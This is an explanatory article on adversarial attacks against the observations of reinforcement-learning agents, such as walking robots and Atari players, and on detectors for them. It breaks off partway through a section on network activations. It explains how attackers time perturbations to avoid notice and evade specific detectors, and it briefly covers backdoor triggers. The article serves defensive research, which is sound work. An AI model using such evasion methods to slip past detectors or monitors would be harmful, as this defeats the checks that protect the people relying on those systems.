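# From detecting adversarial observations to acting on them in reinforcement learning

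## What is an adversarial observation, and what does a detector tell the agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make a long series of decisions by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. Programs trained this way play video games, steer simulated cars and make four-legged robots walk. In most current systems, a neural network turns what the agent senses into an action. A very small change to the network's input, in a carefully computed direction, can change its output a great deal. An *adversarial observation* is an input that an attacker has altered, within some stated limit, to make the agent perform worse. A *detector* is a procedure for noticing the alteration.

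### A walking robot

ANYmal is a four-legged robot with three motorised joints in each leg. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacked two of its walking controllers. At every step, the simpler controller reads 48 numbers: the commanded velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's own velocity, the position and speed of each of the twelve joints, and the twelve joint targets from the previous step. It then outputs twelve new joint targets, and a low-level controller drives the motors towards them.

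The *state* s is the robot's true condition at that step. The *observation* o is the 48 numbers the agent receives. The *policy* π is the network that turns an observation into an action a, or into probabilities over actions. Suppose the reward is high when the robot walks at the commanded speed. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s, and the *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on.

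Suppose the knee sensor on one leg reports the joint as slightly straighter than it is. Working sensors rarely make this error. Shi and colleagues treat errors in modern joint encoders as negligible, and they altered the estimate of the body's orientation instead because it drifts in practice. A false knee reading therefore points to a fault or to someone who can change the data between the encoder and the network.

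### The formal model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state s′. Zhang and colleagues add one thing: for every state s, a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show in its place. In their experiments B(s) is a box around s. Each number may move by at most ε, the *perturbation budget*. One step goes like this:

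1. The robot is in state s.
2. The attacker, who knows s, picks an observation o from B(s).
3. The agent receives only o and draws its action from π(a | o).
4. The robot moves to a new state according to p(s′ | s, a), starting from the true s, and the reward follows from what really happened.

Against a fixed policy, the worst that the attacker can do satisfies

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) · Q(s, a),

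where Q(s, a) also assumes that the attacker keeps attacking. The false observation appears in only one place, inside the policy. Everything else depends on the true state. This differs from ordinary sensor noise, which follows fixed probabilities, because here the error depends on what the attacker knows about the policy.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that finding the best attack on a frozen policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, with the attacker as the agent and the choice of false observation as its action. Shi and colleagues trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, but rewarded it for making the robot fall rather than for lowering the robot's return. A walking robot's reward mostly measures how well it tracks the commanded speed, so an attacker that only minimises this reward may produce a slow robot that never falls.

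An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every starting state. Under attack, the defender may have no such policy, as an example with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on", proves. The agent receives a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the attacker can make any state look like any other.

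Without an attacker, the best policy moves out of state 1 and then stays, for a return of 100 from any starting state. With the attacker, the same policy earns zero because every action it takes is wrong: the attacker shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. An agent that ignores its observations and flips a coin earns 50 from every state, because false observations can't affect its actions. An agent that always stays earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1.

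A policy that was best everywhere would have to match that 100, which means always staying when it reads 2 or 3. It would also have to earn something from state 1, so it must sometimes move on when it reads 1. But then the attacker shows 1 while the truth is 2, and the 100 is gone. (The appendix of the paper misprints some of the transitions; its computed values fit the rules given here.)

It is debatable how much this matters for real robots. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that if the attacker's changes never alter which action is truly best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one under attack. They argue that states where this condition fails make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks. They attribute the vulnerability to the trained network rather than the task, because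 standard training keeps the average error small but leaves a few large errors for an attacker to find. This is plausible for most of a robot's stride, and the three-state example does give the attacker an unrealistically large budget. But the rare states where the condition fails could still make up a larger share of the moments that matter, such as the instant when a foot may or may not have touched the ground, and an attacker would look for them.

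Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would help, since their policies react only to the current observation. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, show that even with memory, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. A best policy with memory exists once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed, and they compute close approximations for small games. In a version of the Atari game Freeway shortened to twelve decisions, the agent's value was 0.857 with no attacker, 0.817 when agent and attacker both used memory, and about 0.759 when neither did. Memory helped there because the agent could detect manipulation over several steps. In a hand-built two-step game, memory on both sides lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0. So using the history of observations, as many detectors do, can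 help the agent, but it isn't guaranteed to when the attacker uses the history too.

### One wrong action, and when to cause it

In the knee example, the false reading makes the policy swing the leg a little late, so the foot lands badly and the body pitches forward. At the next step the attacker can leave the sensors alone, and the agent will get an accurate observation of a robot that is already stumbling.

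Making the agent take action a′ once lowers its expected return by V(s) − Q(s, a′), where Q(s, a′) includes all the rewards that follow from a′. Suppose the robot earns one point for each step it stays upright and γ is 0.99, so steady walking is worth 100 points. A false reading that spoils only one step loses about one point. The same alteration a moment later, when the robot's weight is on one leg, may topple it and lose nearly all 100.

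Zhang and colleagues bound the total loss by a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities (in total variation distance) that any permitted observation can cause. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. At γ = 0.99 this is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but two returns can never differ by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore useful only when the attacker can shift the action probabilities by no more than about one per cent. It still explains the appeal of robust training, which prepares a single policy to act well on altered observations without a detector.

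In their measurements on simulated walkers, a two-legged figure called Walker2d collected 4,620 points per episode undisturbed and 4,480 under random perturbations of up to 0.05 on each normalised reading. Under the strongest attack within the same limit, it collected 914. A simulated humanoid's score fell from 5,271 to 884 under attack with a limit of 0.075, while random perturbations did not lower it. An agent's tolerance of sensor noise is therefore very weak evidence that it can withstand an attacker.

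The first demonstrations date from 2017 and used Atari games. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) attacked policies for four games, trained with three algorithms, by altering every frame with the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, the method computes whether brightening or darkening it would push the policy away from its preferred action, then shifts the pixel by ε in that direction. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. One brightness level in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so saving the frame in that format would erase these changes. The attacker therefore needs access to the pixel values after they are converted to the 0-to-1 scale, which limits who could carry out the attack. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy for the same game also lowered scores, though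 by less, so an attacker can do damage without access to the policy itself.

The same year, Kos and Song (2017) found in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that the timing of an attack matters. Attacking a Pong agent on every tenth frame, about 125 times an episode, did little damage, but attacking only when the agent's value estimate was high, about 120 times an episode, did far more.

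Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, chose when to attack using a different cue, the gap in probability between the agent's most and least preferred actions. In a paddle game, the gap is wide when the ball is about to reach the paddle and narrow when it is far away. Attacking only when the gap was wide reduced agents' reward in five Atari games as much as attacking at every step, but altered only a quarter as many steps. The share of steps that an attacker alters is the *attack ratio*, and Lin and colleagues wanted to keep it low partly to avoid detection.

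These were small agents playing old games, but later work has not removed the weakness. The second controller that Shi and colleagues attacked was state of the art and had been used in an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. A sequence of small false inputs could make it lose its balance on flat ground.

### What a detector computes

At each step, a detector scores how likely it is that someone has altered the observation. It may use only the current observation, or recent observations and actions as well. If the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an *alarm*. The *response* is what the system then does instead of following its normal policy on the received observation. One possible response is to hand control to a second policy, called a *fallback policy*.

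Two rates describe how well the detector works. The *true-positive rate* is the share of altered observations that raise an alarm, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of clean observations that do. A more sensitive threshold raises both. Even a low false-positive rate can cause frequent false alarms in a machine that acts continuously. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second, with a false-positive rate of one per cent, gets a false alarm every two seconds on average. A high true-positive rate can also be misleading. A detector that catches nine in ten altered observations can still fail to protect the agent, because one missed observation may be enough for the attack to succeed.

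Both rates also depend on the attacker. A *static attacker* knows the policy but not the defence. An *adaptive attacker* knows the detector and the response and takes both into account, for instance by choosing only false observations that score below the threshold. The 2017 attackers were static, even those with complete access to the policy, because there was no detector to know about. Lin and colleagues spaced out their attacks to make them less conspicuous, but did not design them to evade a particular detector. A true-positive rate measured against a static attacker is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch an adaptive one.

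### Three threats that look alike

In the case described so far, the robot's readings suddenly look wrong because they are false. The robot is walking safely, and the only danger is how the agent reacts to the readings.

But if someone has shoved the robot, it really is tipping over, and the strange readings are accurate. Shi and colleagues made a simulated ANYmal fall with pushes of at most 100 newtons in each horizontal direction. *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (2022) describes attacks on joint torques that made a simulated four-legged robot fall, while a simulated humanoid withstood them. These attacks change the state or the way it evolves, but the observation remains accurate. For this reason, the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates them from attacks on the observation. A detector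 that reacts to anything unusual may well raise an alarm for both kinds. If the robot responds by distrusting its readings, it will ignore accurate information that it is falling.

In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker interferes with training so that the policy behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, then takes a harmful action. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with training data from altering inputs at run time, and a backdoor can involve both. The trigger could also be genuine, such as an unusual sequence of speed commands. In that case the observation is correct and the perturbation budget is irrelevant. A better estimate of the true state would not help, because the fault is in the policy, which would misbehave on the true state as well.

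Even with those two cases set aside, the agent learns from a correct alarm only that it should not trust the 48 numbers it received. If the attacker has kept to the budget, each true value lies within ε of the number received, but the agent does not know where in that range. The score does not identify an action that suits the possible states either, and the action that the policy would choose from the received observation may be the one the attacker wanted. The motors still need new targets a fiftieth of a second later. If the agent sends none, the legs hold their last position, and a robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall.

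## Why has detection for reinforcement learning lagged behind image classification?

Researchers developed most detectors of altered inputs for image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a single picture. That work grew quickly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection schemes from seven papers, all about a year old or less. New schemes still appear, such as *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) and *KoALA* (2025). *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists ten earlier surveys of defences for computer vision, and all ten cover image classification.

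Surveys list few detectors for reinforcement learning. Schott and colleagues, whose survey cites work from as late as 2026, name three. Wu and colleagues list five in their survey of October 2025, but two of those don't detect altered observations. One blocks unsafe actions, and the other looks for misbehaving agents in a group. Together, the two surveys name at most six detectors of altered observations, and no detector appears in both.

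Raw counts exaggerate the gap, because far more people work on image classification. A fairer measure is the share of defence work that goes into detection. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) divides image defences into better training, for which it cites four papers, and detection, for which it cites eight. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' list for reinforcement learning has twenty methods that change how the agent trains, five detectors and three uses of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. One of the twenty training methods, data-centric robust learning, is actually for image classifiers, though it shares its initials with deep reinforcement learning. Both lists are small and hand-picked, but the difference between them is too large to be explained by a few odd choices.

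A late start does not explain the lag, because Lin and colleagues published a detector in 2017, the same year as the first attacks on game-playing agents. Six years later, in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) called their method the first to investigate detection of adversarial manipulation in deep reinforcement learning. They cite Lin's other 2017 paper, on the timing of attacks, but not the detector. Their claim is wrong as stated, though the narrower version they give in places, that theirs is the first detection of adversarial directions in the "neural loss landscape", may be true. The broad claim passed peer review at a leading conference, which suggests that few people in the field knew the earlier work.

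### Image detectors in Atari games

In two of the papers above, detectors borrowed from image classification did badly when applied to reinforcement learning agents. Borrowing them seemed reasonable because an agent that plays from the screen receives images, and choosing among a handful of joystick moves looks a lot like choosing among labels. If they had worked, the small size of the literature on detection for reinforcement learning would matter less.

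Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested the odds-ratio test, which Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann introduced for image classifiers in 2019. It relies on altered inputs being fragile. An attacker searches for a precise change that tips the network towards the wrong answer, and random noise on top tends to tip it back. With actions in place of labels, the test works like this:

1. Find the action a that the policy prefers for the observation o.
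2. Add random noise η to o, many times over.
3. For each other action b, average the change in log[π(b | o) / π(a | o)] that the noise causes.
4. Raise an alarm if the change is unlike the changes seen on clean observations.

The agents had learned seven Atari games with a standard algorithm, double deep Q-learning. The table gives the share of altered observations that the test caught when its threshold was set to flag one per cent of clean observations.

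| Game | Fast gradient sign | Momentum | Nesterov | DeepFool | Elastic net | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 68.1% | 77.5% | 78.5% | 39.7% | 12.4% | 3.6% |
| RoadRunner | 76.7% | 55.4% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 21.0% | 11.8% |
| Alien | 88.5% | 92.9% | 92.5% | 61.1% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Seaquest | 40.3% | 58.1% | 67.1% | 23.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Boxing | 26.4% | 49.9% | 51.7% | 38.1% | 15.0% | 1.6% |
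| Pong | 42.4% | 67.9% | 68.7% | 36.7% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| Robotank | 91.1% | 77.7% | 75.3% | 60.7% | 5.6% | 3.2% |

The momentum and Nesterov attacks repeat the single step of the fast gradient sign method, with refinements. DeepFool heads for the nearest point at which the network's answer changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack, an earlier invention of the two researchers who tested the ten image detectors, minimises

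c · J(o′) + ‖o′ − o‖²,

where o′ is the altered observation and J is low when the network gives the answer the attacker wants. The second term penalises large changes, so the attacker pays for every bit of distance from the original. The elastic-net attack adds a further penalty that favours changing fewer pixels.

The odds-ratio test is close to useless against these last two attacks. In Seaquest it flagged 0.4% of Carlini–Wagner observations, a smaller share than the 1% of clean observations it flagged. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's detector, which measures how sharply the policy's output curves around an observation, caught between 71% and 99% of Carlini–Wagner observations in the same games. These perturbations therefore leave a detectable trace that the borrowed test misses. An attacker who targeted the odds-ratio test directly reduced its detection rate to between 0.6% and 1.6% in six of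 the games.

In Robotank, the odds-ratio test came close to the curvature detector against the four easier attacks when Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set the threshold to allow many more false alarms. But an agent that acts many times a second can tolerate few of them.

In 2017, Lin and colleagues applied three other image detectors to reinforcement learning. The first, feature squeezing, smooths the image with a small median filter and checks whether the network's output changes. The second uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal images, which should reproduce altered ones badly. The third runs the same frame through the policy network 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and treats disagreement among the runs as a sign of tampering. Across five games and three attacks, with half of all frames altered, all three did worse than the detector Lin and colleagues had designed,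 which predicts the current frame from earlier ones.

Both experiments are weakened by using the image detectors as baselines in papers that proposed something else, since researchers rarely tune a rival's method as hard as their own. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also did not report how the odds-ratio test performs on ordinary images under the same attacks, so their results do not show how much moving it to Atari changed its performance. Together the two papers cover four image detectors and ten games, and both predate the image detectors of 2024 and 2025.

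One plausible reason detectors lose accuracy when moved from image classification to reinforcement learning is that a policy often scores several actions almost equally, as when the ball in a paddle game is far away. A little noise may then change the chosen action even on a clean frame. A detector that relies on such changes needs a looser threshold to keep false alarms at one per cent, so it misses more attacks. A good image classifier seldom gives "cat" and "stop sign" such similar scores. Smoothing may also remove important details in games. The ball in Pong is only a pixel or two across after the usual shrinking of the screen, and a median filter may erase it. Neither paper tested these explanations.

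### A classifier can refuse

Suppose a classifier f has a detector with score d and threshold τ. With the *reject option*, the classifier returns the label f(x) when d(x) ≤ τ and otherwise rejects the input. The attacker succeeds only if the altered image x′ gets the wrong label and d(x′) ≤ τ. Rejecting an altered image counts as a complete success for the defence, and rejecting a clean one causes a minor inconvenience, such as a person having to look at the picture.

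An agent can't refuse in this sense. Pressing no button or repeating the last action is still an action, and its value depends on the state. In Pong, doing nothing is harmless while the ball is far away but loses a point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2017 that image defences aim to "reject" altered inputs, while an agent has to "maneuver" under attack. When their agent acted at random after each alarm, it could not keep up its score. Schott and colleagues describe detection as a way of finding and skipping altered observations, and say it suits settings where the agent does not strictly need to act on each one. That includes a heating controller, which can ignore one temperature reading, but not a walking robot.

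An agent can't refuse to act for long when a detector flags an observation, whereas an image classifier can decline to label a flagged input. This is the best reason to think that an alarm is less useful to an agent than to a classifier. But the difference comes more from the task than from the kind of network. A classifier that reads road signs for a moving car can't refuse for long either, but image benchmarks don't test for this because they leave out the driving.

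It is much less certain whether the missing reject option held back research. Lin and colleagues worked around it by giving the agent a predicted frame to act on. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen measured how well their detector raises alarms but did not test any response to them, despite the "robust decisions" in their title. If the need to act had been the main obstacle, one would expect more papers like theirs, which detect attacks without testing how the agent should respond.

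### Keeping score

Researchers can test an image detector by altering some pictures in a fixed, labelled set and counting the alarms, and others can test a different detector on the same files. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed set, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. After an attack makes a robot stumble, the next observations may be clean but unlike any from normal walking. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set their threshold on a run with no attacker, which is the natural choice. But a detector with a one per cent false-positive rate on such a run may have a far higher rate in the seconds after a successful attack, when the agent most needs usable observations.

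Results also depend on how often the attacker strikes. Lin and colleagues reported *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, at an attack ratio of one half. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered observations and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If half of all observations are altered, 99% of its alarms are correct, but if only one in a hundred is altered, 48% are. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen reported true-positive rates at a fixed false-positive rate, which avoids this problem, but their results can't be compared directly with those of Lin and colleagues.

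Researchers also have to decide which altered frames a detector should catch. Lin and colleagues counted an altered frame as a positive only if it changed the agent's action, arguing that including failed attacks could make a detector look unreasonably good. The rule also suits their own detector, which compares the action probabilities for the received frame with those for a predicted one and has little evidence of an attack when they agree. Even an attack that changes the action may not reduce the agent's reward.

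The choice of which frames to count can change a result greatly. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 frames. The action changes on 400 of them, and on 50 of those the new action loses a point. A detector raises alarms on 390 of the 400 and on 110 of the other 600. Its true-positive rate is 50% if every altered frame counts, and 97.5% if only changed actions count. If the ten changed actions it missed all lost a point, it caught 80% of the frames where the attack lost points. Image classification shares the easier part of this problem, since an altered picture may also keep its label. But one mislabelled picture in a test set usually counts the same as another, whereas the harm from a wrong action varies enormously from one moment to the next.

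There is good evidence that results are hard to compare. Wu and colleagues find no unified standard for evaluating security in reinforcement learning, and say that most studies use their own tasks and attacks. This does not establish that the lack of a standard slowed work on detectors. Atari simulators are free and widely shared, so anyone could publish a set of clean and altered frames recorded from one agent. The set would not capture the consequences of the agent's actions, but it would still allow a basic comparison of detectors. Early work on image detectors was not much better organised before Carlini and Wagner put ten of the detectors through the same tests.

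### Training instead of detecting

Schott and colleagues call adversarial training, in which the agent faces attacks while it learns, the most used defence in reinforcement learning. Similarly, Wu and colleagues count twenty training methods and five detectors. Of all the proposed causes of the lag, the one with the most direct evidence is that researchers mostly worked on robust training instead of detection. But this is close to restating the lag, and it does not explain why they chose training.

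Detection has probably lagged partly because robust training is useful even when there is no attacker. Engineers usually train robots in simulation, where friction, weight and motor response never quite match the real machine. Schott and colleagues recommend adversarial training for this mismatch as well as for deliberate attacks. A robotics laboratory with no interest in security therefore has a reason to develop it, and the resulting policy produces an action at every step, so no one has to decide what an alarm means. A detector of tampered observations is useful to fewer people. This explanation is an inference from what the methods can do, as neither survey asked researchers about their motives.

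Some of the interest in detection came from disappointment with adversarial training. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen cite evidence that adversarially trained agents can still be attacked, even by attackers without access to the network, and that they generalise less well than normally trained agents. They argue that since it may be impossible to make a network fully robust, the natural next aim is to detect the manipulation.

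Another proposed cause is that image detectors kept failing against attackers who knew about them, which damaged detection's reputation. The failures are well documented. Carlini and Wagner broke all ten schemes they tested. Lin and colleagues knew of that result when they published their detector. They assumed a static attacker and called defence against an adaptive one an open problem.

Lost confidence in detection after its failures may have contributed a little to the lag, but this is the weakest of the explanations. Image researchers were closest to those failures and still kept building detectors. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, for example, starts from the view that a fixed, predictable detector is insufficient against a fully informed attacker, and proposes a large bank of detectors from which the defender picks at random. Training-based defences had a poor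 record in 2017 as well. Lin and colleagues wrote that adversarial training and distillation were not effective against attacks that search for the best perturbation.

### Evidence that a single image lacks

An agent has one advantage over an image classifier, which gets a single picture with no history. At step t, the agent has the earlier observations o₁, …, oₜ₋₁ and its own actions a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, so it can estimate how likely the new observation is given everything before it. This is a much stricter test than whether the observation looks normal. In Pong, for example, a frame showing the ball on the left may be ordinary by itself but impossible one step after a frame that showed it on the right.

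Lin and colleagues built their detector on this idea. They argue that history also hinders an informed attacker, who can't change observations already in the agent's memory. To corrupt the recent past, the attacker would have to begin several steps early, and every extra altered frame is another chance to be caught. This argument depends on the memory being secure and the early changes being easy to detect. An attacker who is present from the first step can supply a consistent false history.

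An agent's actions alone can be evidence of an attack. Wu and colleagues describe a detector called AD3 that learns the normal pattern in an agent's sequence of actions and raises an alarm when the pattern shifts. It is less sensitive to attacks that are infrequent or aimed at particular actions, and it can raise many false alarms in short tasks, which provide few actions to judge from. These limits arise because a pattern takes time to show.

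Rewards could also help detect altered observations. If the agent's readings indicate no problem while its reward collapses, something is wrong with the readings or with the agent's understanding of the world. But many agents receive no reward after training, and Schott and colleagues treat the reward function as used only in training. Neither survey describes a detector that uses rewards to identify altered observations.

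Detectors for reinforcement learning have so far made uneven use of these advantages. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's curvature detector scores each observation separately and ignores what the agent did before. They say its underlying theory applies to any model that turns a high-dimensional input into a probability distribution, which includes an image classifier.

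## What signals reveal that an observation has been tampered with?

When a walking controller acts fifty times a second, a detector has a fiftieth of a second to stop a bad action. An alarm half a minute later is too late to prevent that action, but it can still end the walk or bring an engineer. If the agent is to discard false readings and rely on older ones, the detector must also identify which readings are false. It must do this with what the deployed system provides, and many systems provide no reward after training and no access to the policy's weights.

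Detectors differ greatly on these points because they measure different things. Some test each observation as it arrives, while another monitors only the agent's actions for most of a minute.

### Curvature around an observation

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen look for a trace of the attacker's search in the shape of the policy around an observation. They start from a cost. For an observation o and a target distribution τ over actions,

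J(o, τ) = −Σₐ τ(a) log π(a | o).

If τ puts all its weight on one action, J is minus the logarithm of that action's probability. It is close to zero when the policy is nearly certain to take the action, and large when the action is unlikely. The detector always uses the action that the policy prefers at the received observation. If that action has a probability of 0.9, J is about 0.105.

The detector then shifts the observation by a small step η and compares the actual cost there with a first-order prediction, which treats J as a straight slope:

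J̃ = J(o) + ∇J(o) · η.

The gradient ∇J lists how fast J changes with each number in the observation. The actual cost comes from running the policy on o + η, and the test statistic is the difference:

L = J(o + η) − J̃.

If J were linear, L would be zero, so L measures how much J curves. For small steps, L is roughly ½ ηᵀHη, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. The paper drops the factor ½, which doesn't affect detection because the threshold is set from values of L computed the same way.

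H is too large to compute during play. Four stacked game frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 28,224 numbers, which gives H nearly 800 million entries. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen therefore check a single direction, η = ε · sign(∇J) / ‖∇J‖₂, where ε scales the detector's step and is not the attacker's budget. This takes one gradient and two runs of the policy. Dividing by the gradient's length makes the step longer where the slope is gentle, so L reflects steepness as well as curvature.

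A short proof gives a reason to expect a different L after an attack. Suppose the attacker looks for a nearby observation o′ at which the policy prefers a wrong action, by minimising

f(o′) = J(o′, τ) + D(o′).

Here τ puts its weight on the wrong action, and D is a penalty for moving away from the true observation. Suppose also that D curves upwards by at most c in any direction, as (c/2)‖o′ − o‖² does. If the search ends at a local minimum, f can't curve downwards in any direction there. Now let v be the direction, of length 1, in which J curves downwards most sharply, and call that curvature λ. Then

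0 ≤ vᵀ(∇²f)v = λ + vᵀ(∇²D)v ≤ λ + c,

so λ ≥ −c. If J bent downwards more sharply than the penalty bends upwards, the attacker could slide further along v and find a better o′.

No such limit applies to a clean observation. Training adjusts the network's weights over all the states the agent visits, not the pixels of one frame, so J may bend sharply downwards at a clean frame. The proof doesn't establish that it does, but in experiments L clustered around a negative value on clean frames and was clearly higher on altered ones.

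Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set the threshold without examples of attacks. They run the agent with no attacker and record the mean L̄ and standard deviation σ of the statistic L. The detector raises an alarm when |L − L̄| > tσ, with t chosen to give the false-positive rate they want. Suppose L averages −0.060 on clean frames with a standard deviation of 0.015, and t is 3. A frame with L = −0.005 is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so it raises an alarm.

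The table gives true-positive rates against static attackers across seven Atari games, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The last column is for a simpler version of the detector, which adds random noise to the observation and measures the raw change in J.

| Attack | Curvature detector | Its weakest game | Random-noise version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.4–100% | Boxing | 41.3–99.0% |
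| Momentum | 91.0–100% | Boxing | 47.0–99.1% |
| Nesterov | 86.5–100% | Boxing | 57.4–99.7% |
| DeepFool | 86.0–99.6% | Seaquest | 26.8–93.6% |
| Elastic net | 68.7–94.3% | Seaquest | 21.2–74.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 71.3–98.8% | Robotank | 11.9–78.5% |

These results are strong, but they don't fit the proof well. The Carlini–Wagner attack, with its distance penalty, is almost exactly the search that the proof describes, yet it is among the hardest to detect. The fast gradient sign method takes one step and doesn't settle in a minimum, but the detector catches nearly all of its frames. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks violate their assumption and argue that limiting the distance has a similar effect. They may be right, but the detection rates are better evidence for the method than the theory is.

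The alarm identifies a single observation and can come before the agent acts on it, which is ideal timing for a response. But in Robotank the detector misses 29% of Carlini–Wagner frames, so an attacker who alters only one decisive frame has more than a one-in-four chance of escaping notice. The detector also needs the policy's weights, and the published version works only for policies that choose from a list of actions. ANYmal's twelve continuous joint targets would need a different cost function. The published algorithm also doesn't specify what the agent should do after an alarm.

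### Habits in the agent's actions

AD3, the action-sequence detector in Wu and colleagues' survey, needs far less access. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built it on the observation that a trained agent has habits. After moving the paddle up, for instance, it may usually move up again. An attack that changes many actions disturbs these habits, and the detector can notice this without examining a single frame. It works as follows:

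1. Run the agent for 12 episodes with no attacker, and count how often each action b follows each action a. This gives the normal probabilities P(b | a).
2. Run 24 more clean episodes, measure how far each one strays from P, and set a threshold near the top of the values seen.
3. During use, build the same probabilities Q(b | a) for the current episode. After a warm-up of t₁ steps, start measuring the distance between Q and P.
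4. Raise an alarm if the distance stays high during a window of t₂ steps.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the current episode's probabilities Q come first and the normal probabilities P second, the divergence for a given previous action a is Σ_b Q(b | a) log[Q(b | a) / P(b | a)]. Suppose that after "up" an agent normally chooses up, stay and down with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, but in the current episode chooses them with probabilities 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. The divergence is then 0.61, mostly because "down" has become much more frequent. It would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched.

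Tekgul and colleagues tested AD3 on three games, with three differently trained agents per game and five attacks per agent. They designed three of the attacks themselves, using *universal perturbations*, patterns that the attacker computes in advance and adds unchanged throughout an episode. Adding one takes about 0.03 milliseconds, well within the 17 milliseconds between frames. No attack changed a pixel by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

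In Pong, AD3 had perfect precision and recall in all fifteen combinations of agent and attack, where recall is the share of attacked episodes that raise an alarm. In Freeway, its precision was always perfect, but recall fell to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in three of the fifteen combinations. In those three, the attack changed only 20 to 30% of the agent's actions. The agent's score stayed high when the attack changed few actions, so these misses are less serious than they look.

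AD3 did worse in Breakout. For the agent trained by deep Q-learning, it had a precision of 0.7 and perfect recall against four attacks, but both figures were 0.2 against the fifth. If the test used ten attacked and ten clean episodes, a precision of 0.7 with perfect recall means about four false alarms in the ten clean episodes. For the agent trained by proximal policy optimisation, another common algorithm, precision was 0.8 against several attacks. In their slides about the work, Tekgul and colleagues call AD3 "not effective" in Breakout for these two agents because of its false alarms. AD3 did well only for the third agent, with perfect precision and a single recall score below 1. All these figures probably overstate AD3's performance a little, because Tekgul and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the best balance of precision and recall in each case.

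The trouble in Breakout comes from the delay before the alarm. An attacked game can end after 112 decisions, so Tekgul and colleagues cut the warm-up to 60 steps and the window to 40, but a normal game's action counts are still erratic after 60 steps. In Pong they could use a warm-up of 400 steps and a window of 200. The agent makes 15 decisions a second, so the alarm comes after about 40 seconds.

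By then the attacker may have altered hundreds of observations, and AD3 can't identify which. Its alarm applies to the whole episode, so the natural response is to stop playing, and Tekgul and colleagues propose that an agent in a game it could lose should suspend or forfeit the episode when the alarm sounds. In their Pong test, the share of lost games fell from 100% to zero. But they counted a game as not lost whenever the alarm came before the end, so the result shows only that AD3 raised the alarm before the games ended. It is little evidence of how well the alarm would protect machines that can't suspend what they're doing, such as a walking robot, which may already have fallen after 40 seconds of false readings.

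One practical advantage of AD3 is that it needs only the agent's actions. An operator could run it on a separate computer that reads the commands sent to the motors, without access to the agent's neural network or its inputs.

### Activity inside the network

A neural network computes intermediate numbers, called *activations*, between its input and its output. An altered observation may look ordinary but still produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues tested this on a simulated motorway. Their driving agent receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and chooses among five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Its network has two layers of 256 units, so every observation produces 512 activations.

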